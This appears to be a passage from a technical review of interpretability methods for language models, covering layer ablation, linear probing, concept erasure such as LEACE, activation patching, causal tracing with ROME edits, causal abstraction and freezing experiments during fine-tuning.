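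MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, but the largest drop in accuracy is ten times as large on GSM8K. Both results come from the same model, so the location of mathematical ability can't fully explain the difference. The type of answer probably contributes, but the questions also differ, and the model may have had less accuracy to lose on MathQA.

Results for one model don't always apply to another. Llama 3.1 8B retrieved values almost perfectly as long as its first layers remained, but the older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy when Song and colleagues removed layer 8 or layer 10. Removing a single head from layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

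The important layers are also unevenly distributed in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. When Song and colleagues removed certain middle or late layers from Qwen3-8B, its GSM8K score fell sharply with its thinking mode on or off. Layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. The largest drops exceeded 50 points. Models explicitly trained in step-by-step reasoning generally withstood layer removal better.

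In Qwen3-8B, removing any one of certain heads from layer 35, the last layer, lowered accuracy by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads", but the experiment doesn't show that they do the reasoning. The last layer can't pass intermediate results to later positions except through the tokens the model writes. Its heads may be essential for writing the right number or giving the answer in the expected form, even if earlier layers have done the reasoning.

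Song and colleagues also conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across depth, whereas Nepal and colleagues find that the critical layers stay the same. Their results conflict less than these conclusions seem to. A distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on GSM8K than the base model and was slightly more robust to removing deep layers, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones. Distillation may change how much accuracy a model loses when a layer is removed without changing which layers matter most.

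## Where is information readable, and does the model use it there?

Lad and colleagues' probes for word meaning worked best near the middle of the network, but that doesn't show that the model uses the information there. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove the information, which is difficult without removing something else.

### Training a probe on frozen activations

To train a probe for parts of speech, researchers run labelled sentences through the model and save the activation vector h for each word at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

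p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W has one row of weights for each part of speech, b is a vector of constants, and p gives the probability of each label. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on sentences it hasn't seen, then train a new probe for the next layer.

Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute itself. A large neural network might compute the part of speech from other information in h, so its accuracy would be poor evidence about the layer. Even a linear probe needs a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a probe on BERT identifies twelve coarse parts of speech with 92 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the most common one would give 32 per cent. The paper also cites earlier work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes beat chance on labels with no linguistic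 meaning. Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels or by probing a network with random weights.

### The best layer, and the best place within it

Developers often use a language model's last layer for features in other tasks, such as sorting reviews by sentiment. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether another layer would work better by comparing layers on 32 text tasks. They used Transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

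Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but haven't yet specialised in the pretraining task. To measure how much a layer compresses its input, they compute the dot product of every pair of token vectors in a prompt and find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p(i), and

entropy = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

Two perpendicular token vectors of equal length give shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69, while two identical vectors give shares of 1 and 0 and an entropy of 0. In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, so token vectors there vary in fewer directions. But BERT shows little of this compression, and its intermediate layers still outperform its last one, so compression can't fully explain why intermediate layers do better.

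Each layer also has several places to attach a probe. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight of them, including the output of attention, the normalised input to the MLP, and the MLP's hidden activations. They ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on language and vision models. The usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer, was rarely the best. Choosing the layer and the place together improved accuracy much more than choosing only the layer.

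A full search takes a lot of computation, so Odonnat and colleagues also looked for one fixed choice for each kind of model. In the table, "gain" is how much the best combination of layer and place would improve on the usual choice.

| | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 15 models, 18 image datasets | 9 models, 24 text tasks |
| Fixed choice | Hidden activations of the last layer's MLP | Normalised input to the MLP at 60% of the model's depth |
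| Share of the gain from the fixed choice | 42% | 86% |
| Share from the best layer's residual stream | 32% | 39% |

In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the fixed choice raised average accuracy from 61.5 to 64.2 per cent, close to the best combination's 64.3. The residual stream at the same depth reached 62.6.

The model computes the MLP's input by normalising the stream, so that input can't contain information the stream lacks. Normalising may still help the probe, because Odonnat and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens in a text before training it, and normalising first prevents a few very long vectors from dominating the average. In vision models, the MLP's hidden activations usually have more entries than the stream, which gives the probe more features to use. Odonnat and colleagues chose both fixed places after seeing the test results, so the shares may be lower for new models and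 datasets.

The two papers partly disagree about vision. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, kept rising to the last layer in four of five vision models. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, and they concluded that this kind of training makes middle layers the most useful. Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers could also give the best accuracy in other vision models, for instance on a dataset of simple drawings. Probing a better place in the model helped more on datasets where the usual probe did badly (rank correlation 0.87). When they trained probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier. ImageNet may be too similar to the models' training data to show this effect. Fine-tuning a model on the new data made accuracy rise steadily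 towards the last layer.

### Removing a property by projection

A probe may read information most accurately at a layer where the model doesn't use it, so researchers try to erase the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The simplest way is to remove the direction that a probe has found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

For example, if h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2, so h′ is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and w is 0, as it is for any input after this projection, so the original probe gives the same output for every input. The component of h perpendicular to w doesn't change. This is zero ablation of a direction, so the choice of replacement value matters here too.

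One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property in another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the process, in a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project out all the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

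They tried this on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, to remove words' associations with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network could still recover the associations with 85 per cent accuracy, so the method had only stopped linear classifiers from detecting them.

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which applies this erasure inside a model and measures the effect on the model's own task. They erased properties from BERT's last layer and tested whether the model could still predict each word. The intact model was right 94 per cent of the time because the words were visible in the input. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

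| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, this erasure mostly harmed predictions of function words. Accuracy dropped from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners, such as "the", and from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In one case, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

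Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage erasing a property did. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that erasure will do much damage.

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because erasing them meant removing 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries, which destroys almost everything in them. Elazar and colleagues tested whether the erasure had removed other information too by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. When the model could see the words, its accuracy returned to 97 per cent for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations. Erasing grammatical relations had therefore also removed other information that the model needed.

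### Refitting the probe

Many researchers still delete a single probe direction and use the change in task accuracy to judge whether the model needs the property the probe detects. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trains a new probe on the altered activations to test whether the deletion removes that property.

Jiang trained 60 small networks, including Transformers and several recurrent designs, on three artificial tasks. The first, parity, is to determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The second is to track the order of three items through a series of rearrangements, and the third is to track how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

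Deleting the direction reduced the networks' own task accuracy by close to a third for brackets, but by at most 4.9 per cent for parity and rearrangements. The new probe could still read both bracket depth and parity after the deletion. Without that result, a researcher might conclude from the accuracy changes that the networks needed bracket depth but not parity.

A two-coordinate example from the paper shows how this can happen. Let y be 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even, and suppose a layer stores it twice:

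h = (y, y)

If the probe uses only the first copy, w is (1, 0) and the projection gives

h′ = (y, y) − y(1, 0) = (0, y).

The original probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first copy, the model also fails, even though y is still present. If they use the second, the model works as before, even though it needs y. So we can't tell from either result whether the model can do without y.

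### Erasing every readable direction

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete many directions at once. The results use relative loss:

relative loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (intact accuracy − chance)

A relative loss of 1 means accuracy has fallen to chance. For example, if a model has 98 per cent accuracy on a two-way choice, a relative loss of 0.71 lowers it to about 64 per cent.

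Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity, then tested them. Erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while deleting random subspaces of up to the same 256 dimensions lowered it by less than 0.03. Deleting a single probe direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 per cent and Mamba's by almost nothing. Jiang concludes that the models relied on representations that had seemed irrelevant.

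This is good evidence that the single-direction test can miss a dependence, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Pythia's result varied widely across four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Erasure at this scale was also incomplete. Across 16 runs covering both models on parity and brackets, probe accuracy reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions in only 4. On the bracket task, random deletion alone lowered Pythia's performance by 0.42, because 256 directions are a third of the layer's width.

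The tasks also make a large loss likely. Jiang probes for the same answer the model must output, and for Pythia on parity, erases it in the last three of the model's twelve layers. Removing the answer just before the output should cause failure regardless of where the model computed it. Erasing parts of speech from BERT is a more informative test of whether the model uses the information, because BERT's task is to predict a word, not its part of speech.

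Jiang's paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest layer-by-layer experiment uses a model with only 410 million parameters. The refit test needs little enough compute to run on much larger models, but the exact losses may not carry over to them or to ordinary language.

### How many directions does a property occupy?

Nullspace projection can take hundreds of directions to erase a property that needs far fewer. In the two-copy example, a probe that gave both copies equal weight would have w = (1, 1)/√2. The dot product h·w is then √2·y, and

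h′ = (y, y) − √2·y·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0).

A single projection removes both copies, so whether y remains depends on which direction the researcher deletes as well as how many copies the layer stores.

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear probe can predict a property better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. This is because a linear probe's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activation. In the example, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so removing the direction between them is enough. This method is called mean projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the remaining vectors less.

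LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest change to the activations that makes the class averages equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the directions that correlate with the property, and then reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a property with two classes, such as parity, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. The number of directions that nullspace projection has to remove is therefore a poor measure of how redundantly a layer stores a property.

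Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The intact model again predicted 94 per cent of visible words correctly.

| Property | Method | Projections | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
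| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | Nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For fine parts of speech, nullspace projection did less damage than random removal, so the large drop in accuracy it caused isn't evidence that BERT uses them. The more targeted methods do provide such evidence, because removing the same number of random directions had little effect. But they suggest a much smaller effect than Elazar and colleagues' original experiment, in which erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points. With LEACE, accuracy fell by only 4 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy returned to about 97 per cent, which suggests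 that the targeted methods had removed little else of importance.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Information about a property can remain even when the class averages are equal. Suppose a property is present when two coordinates have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent when they differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so linear erasure has nothing to remove, but a later MLP can still compute the property exactly. A straight line can also classify three of the four points correctly by separating (1, 1) from the others. This is consistent with the LEACE guarantee, which covers convex losses, not accuracy.

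Later layers of BERT seem to recover erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, as long as the words were visible. To keep a property out of the whole network, *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

Other methods target nonlinear encodings. *Shielded Representations* (2023) changes each activation using the gradients of a neural-network probe. However, Jiang cites earlier work in which protection against one nonlinear probe failed against another. If a model still performs well after linear erasure, it may not need the property, or it may be using a form that the erasure left intact.

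### Readable layers and fragile layers

Jiang also compared the layer where a probe works best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction does most damage. On the bracket task, these were different layers in both Pythia models:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (layers 0–11) | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M (layers 0–23) | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |

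Mamba-130M showed the same order, with its most fragile layer four layers before its most readable one. But the choice of most readable layer is partly arbitrary, because probe accuracy in Pythia-160M was already close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards, making layer 7 almost as readable as layer 11. The losses at the fragile layers also varied greatly between training runs, and in Pythia-410M the standard deviation was larger than the average. The gap also depends on the task. On parity and rearrangements, Pythia-160M was most readable and most fragile at the same layer, the last one, though the losses there were small. A fragile layer isn't necessarily where the model relies on the information most, because the information remains readable after one direction is deleted.

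Elazar and colleagues used nullspace projection and found a similar gap in BERT between where information is readable and where the model uses it. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, erasing information about coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. When the words were visible, probes could read parts of speech with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but erasing that information did the most damage at layer 11.

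## What can be learned by swapping activations between inputs?

Erasing information from a layer can show that a model does worse without it. Activation patching instead swaps in information from another prompt, usually one that differs in a single fact.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between them finds components that handle the landmark. Swapping between the first prompt and an Italian version of it would instead find components that handle the language. A component that only represents that the answer must be a place does the same thing in both English prompts, so swapping activations between them can't detect it.

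### Restoring and corrupting

Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Restoring, or denoising, puts an activation saved from the clean run into the corrupted run. Corrupting, or noising, puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which is the same as counterfactual ablation.

A common score for restoring is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

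recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after a patch. The patch recovers 2 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 25 per cent. If these are the only two possible answers, the probabilities of "Rome" are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.119, so the recovery measured by probability is only 10.5 per cent. Probabilities change little until the logits are nearly equal, so they understate the effect of components that each make a modest contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023).

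But the logit difference can also mislead. A patch that merely broke the model, giving the two cities equal logits, would raise the difference from −4 to 0 and score 50 per cent. Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

Restoring tests whether an activation suffices to bring back the answer, because the rest of the run starts out corrupted. Corrupting tests whether the activation is needed, because everything else starts out clean. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

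| What C requires | Restoring A or B alone | Corrupting A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

Backup heads resemble the second row, so corrupting one head can make it look less important than it is.

A component that suffices in this sense may not perform the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its saved value already includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone fails, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either component during a run on the original prompt disrupts the answer, so this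 test finds both.

### Tracing facts to the middle MLPs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts by restoring activations, a method they called causal tracing. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored activations at one position and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

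Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

The restored residual stream vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so the result doesn't show that layer 15 itself recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the stream while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers depended little on the MLPs. Holding attention fixed produced no such pattern. This is better evidence that recall depends on the MLPs in between. Meng and colleagues proposed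 that middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) later reproduced the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and found that the gap between holding MLPs fixed and holding attention fixed was largest in layers 3 to 10 of 26. The details depend on how the input is corrupted, though. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still give the right answer. Replacing the noise with a constant, as Li and Janson did, also changed which attention layers stood out. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, so a trace identifies a range of layers more reliably than a single one.

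### The traced layer and the best layer to edit

If middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps a key k, the hidden activations for a subject, to a value Wk. To store a new fact, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer for the subject's key k*, then changes the matrix to

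W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C records how the entries of keys vary together in ordinary text, and using it helps the edit disturb other memories as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. On a set of 10,000 statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they compared the recovery from restoring the MLPs around a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result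 raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from edits failing there, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, the same input that tracing uses.

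Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never stored the fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 2 to the logit of "Seattle" when the subject is the Space Needle. An edit that makes layer 12 add 5 to the logit of "Paris" for the same subject would change the answer while leaving layer 5 unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in this way.

Tracing is therefore evidence of where activations carry information about the subject as the model processes these prompts, but not of which weights store the fact or which are best to change. A successful edit shows that a layer can determine the answer, but not that it did so before the edit. Hase and colleagues don't regard their result as a refutation of tracing, but it makes ROME's success only weak evidence that tracing found the right layers.

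### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching is a more demanding test when researchers have a specific algorithm in mind, because they can then predict what the model should output after a swap, even when that output would be wrong for both inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) develops the general theory. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

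In one standard test, the input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is true if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. An algorithm could solve this by computing two variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and checking whether they have the same value.

| Input | Left pair equal | Right pair equal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | True | False | False |
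| Source: A, B, C, C | False | True | False |
| Base with the source's left variable | False | False | True |

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on the base input but replace the activations they have matched to the left variable with those from the source input. If the match is right, the network should now output "true", although it outputs "false" for both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

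The variable may not correspond to particular neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual solution, distributed alignment search. It multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which amounts to choosing new axes, and assigns the variable to k of the new coordinates. The intervention swaps those coordinates and converts the vector back:

h′ = R⁻¹ [k coordinates of R h(source), the rest of R h(base)]

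Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on new swaps. The network's own weights stay fixed, but because the search selects directions that produce the predicted behaviour, it may find some that the network doesn't normally use for the variable.

### Can a flexible mapping fit any algorithm?

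The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has, for every possible output, an activation that leads to it. A sufficiently complex mapping can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The researcher would then be attributing to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

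Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. On the four-item task, a linear mapping became much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network, which seemed to show where the variables were available. With a nonlinear mapping, the difference between layers disappeared, and the mapping was more than 80 per cent accurate even for a network with random weights.

They found the same problem in Pythia models on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear mappings aligned all the models with the algorithm, including the 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The alignment was perfect when the weights were random. High accuracy under a nonlinear mapping therefore doesn't show that a network implements the algorithm, or even that it can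 do the task.

One reply is that the theorem only proves that a mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, one proposed algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every mapping they tried, though they attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity. But the perfect scores on random Pythia models came from held-out examples, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't enough to rule out a misleading match.

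Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. We would expect this if they were detecting something that training had created. But linear mappings could miss variables stored nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but reports no known example of a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear storage in neural networks strong. These positions are compatible, because evidence that a network encodes a concept nonlinearly does not show that it uses that encoding as a variable in an algorithm.

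Researchers can also run the same search on a random network of the same design. If the mapping fits both networks equally well, its accuracy isn't evidence about what training produced.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Even a swap along one linear direction can work for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues, whose critique Sutter and colleagues cite, called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer represents a number x as

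h = (x, 0, x)

and later layers compute 2 × (second coordinate) + (third coordinate). The output is x, and the network gets it entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate contains x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0 on normal inputs.

Suppose the base input has x = 1, the source has x = 3, and we swap only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of this difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for the source. The swap appears to isolate the variable perfectly, but it uses the difference in the first coordinate to activate the second and leaves the third, which the network normally uses, unchanged.

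Swapping both of the first two coordinates gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. This reveals the problem, because the larger swap includes the original direction. Swapping the entire activation wouldn't reveal it, because that also changes the third coordinate and gives the expected output of 3.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the technical definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Showing that part of a direction has no effect on the output is not enough to discredit a swap. Suppose a layer stores x as (x, x) and later layers use only the first coordinate. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes both copies to the source's value, as a normal run on the source would. The second coordinate has no effect on the output,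 but the swap activates nothing dormant. The concern about illusions is therefore strongest when a patch produces activations that normal inputs never produce.

The reply hasn't settled the matter. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a mapping more flexible than a rotation could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the mapping isn't always a solution, because rotations sometimes failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks.

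### Circuits that serve every task

A component that patching correctly identifies as important for one task may also be important for almost any other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC science questions.

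Patching every component separately would have required too many runs, so the researchers estimated each component's effect. One method, EAP-IG, multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts by the average gradient of the correct answer's log probability at several points between the two prompts. They also used RelP, which calculates the gradient differently. The top 10 per cent of components formed the circuit for each example, and the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for 1,000 examples formed the circuit for the task. The researchers did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs, and again with individual MLP neurons.

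"Reuse" in the table is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation (points) | Gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
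| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. Mean ablation, with averages taken over the target task's corrupted prompts, produced the same pattern. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97.

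The circuits lack specificity partly because they are so large. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit for a single example contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLPs on average, depending on the task. Removing that many MLPs would probably harm performance on any task, and it leaves too few others for a random control of the same composition. RelP's circuits contained more attention heads and were slightly more specific, but removing them did little more damage than removing random sets of components. It lowered accuracy by only 11 per cent of its original level beyond what the control did, compared with 56 per cent for EAP-IG.

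The choice of method also affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Addition was an exception. When the researchers removed only the components of the addition circuit that were not also in another task's circuit, the models lost 95 per cent of their accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing such components harmed accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. None of the six tasks required a long written answer, and larger models may have enough capacity to keep their circuits more separate.

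## What does freezing layers during fine-tuning show about where skills are stored?

Ablation and patching alter a model that has finished training. In a freezing experiment, researchers keep some of the weights fixed while training the model further on a new task or new text, then compare the result with a model whose weights could all change.

If a model learns a task with some layers frozen, those layers did not need to change. The skill may still depend on them, so this result doesn't show that it is stored in the trained layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1 in the first layer and by 2 in the second, so that it outputs 2x, and a new task requires 6x. Training can raise the second factor to 6 if the first layer is frozen, or the first factor to 3 if the second layer is frozen. The skill therefore seems to be in a different layer in each experiment. But in both trained networks,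 setting either factor to zero makes the output zero, so the frozen layer is as necessary as the trained one.

A failure to learn is also ambiguous. If no attention head brings a number to the position where the model has to add it, training the MLP there won't help. Unfreezing attention would solve the problem, even if the MLP then did all the addition.

### Memorising text with attention frozen

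In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested which parts of a small model have to change for it to memorise text. They continued pretraining Pythia 160M from an intermediate checkpoint and inserted new passages into the training data at a controlled rate. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with up to 64 tokens of a passage and counted how many of the next 64 it reproduced before its first mistake.

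When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, a model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as a model with all its weights trainable. When each passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only the attention wasn't enough for the model to memorise a passage. Whether a component has to change for the model to memorise a passage therefore depends on how often the passage appears.

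Huang and colleagues conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary for this kind of memorisation, while the model can largely reuse its attention from ordinary pretraining. The comparison is uneven because the MLPs contain 35 per cent of the model's weights and attention only 17 per cent. Attention patterns can also change when the attention weights are frozen, because the trained MLPs change the inputs that later heads use to compute their queries and keys.

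Another of their experiments supports the idea of reuse. They took a model that had memorised the passages with all weights trainable, and a control model trained from the same checkpoint without those passages. They then gave individual attention and MLP components of the control model the inputs that the same components received in the memorising model. In most layers, this increased how often the control model produced the next memorised token by more than half as much as inserting the memorising model's output did. The control model's own weights could therefore produce much of the effect when given the right inputs.

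The share was only about 30 per cent in a few components, including attention in layers 1 and 4. Attention in these layers had apparently changed when it was free to, even though freezing all attention reduced the number of tokens the model memorised by only about a fifth. A freezing experiment shows which changes the model can do without, but the model may still make those changes when nothing is frozen.

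### Frozen weights with changing inputs

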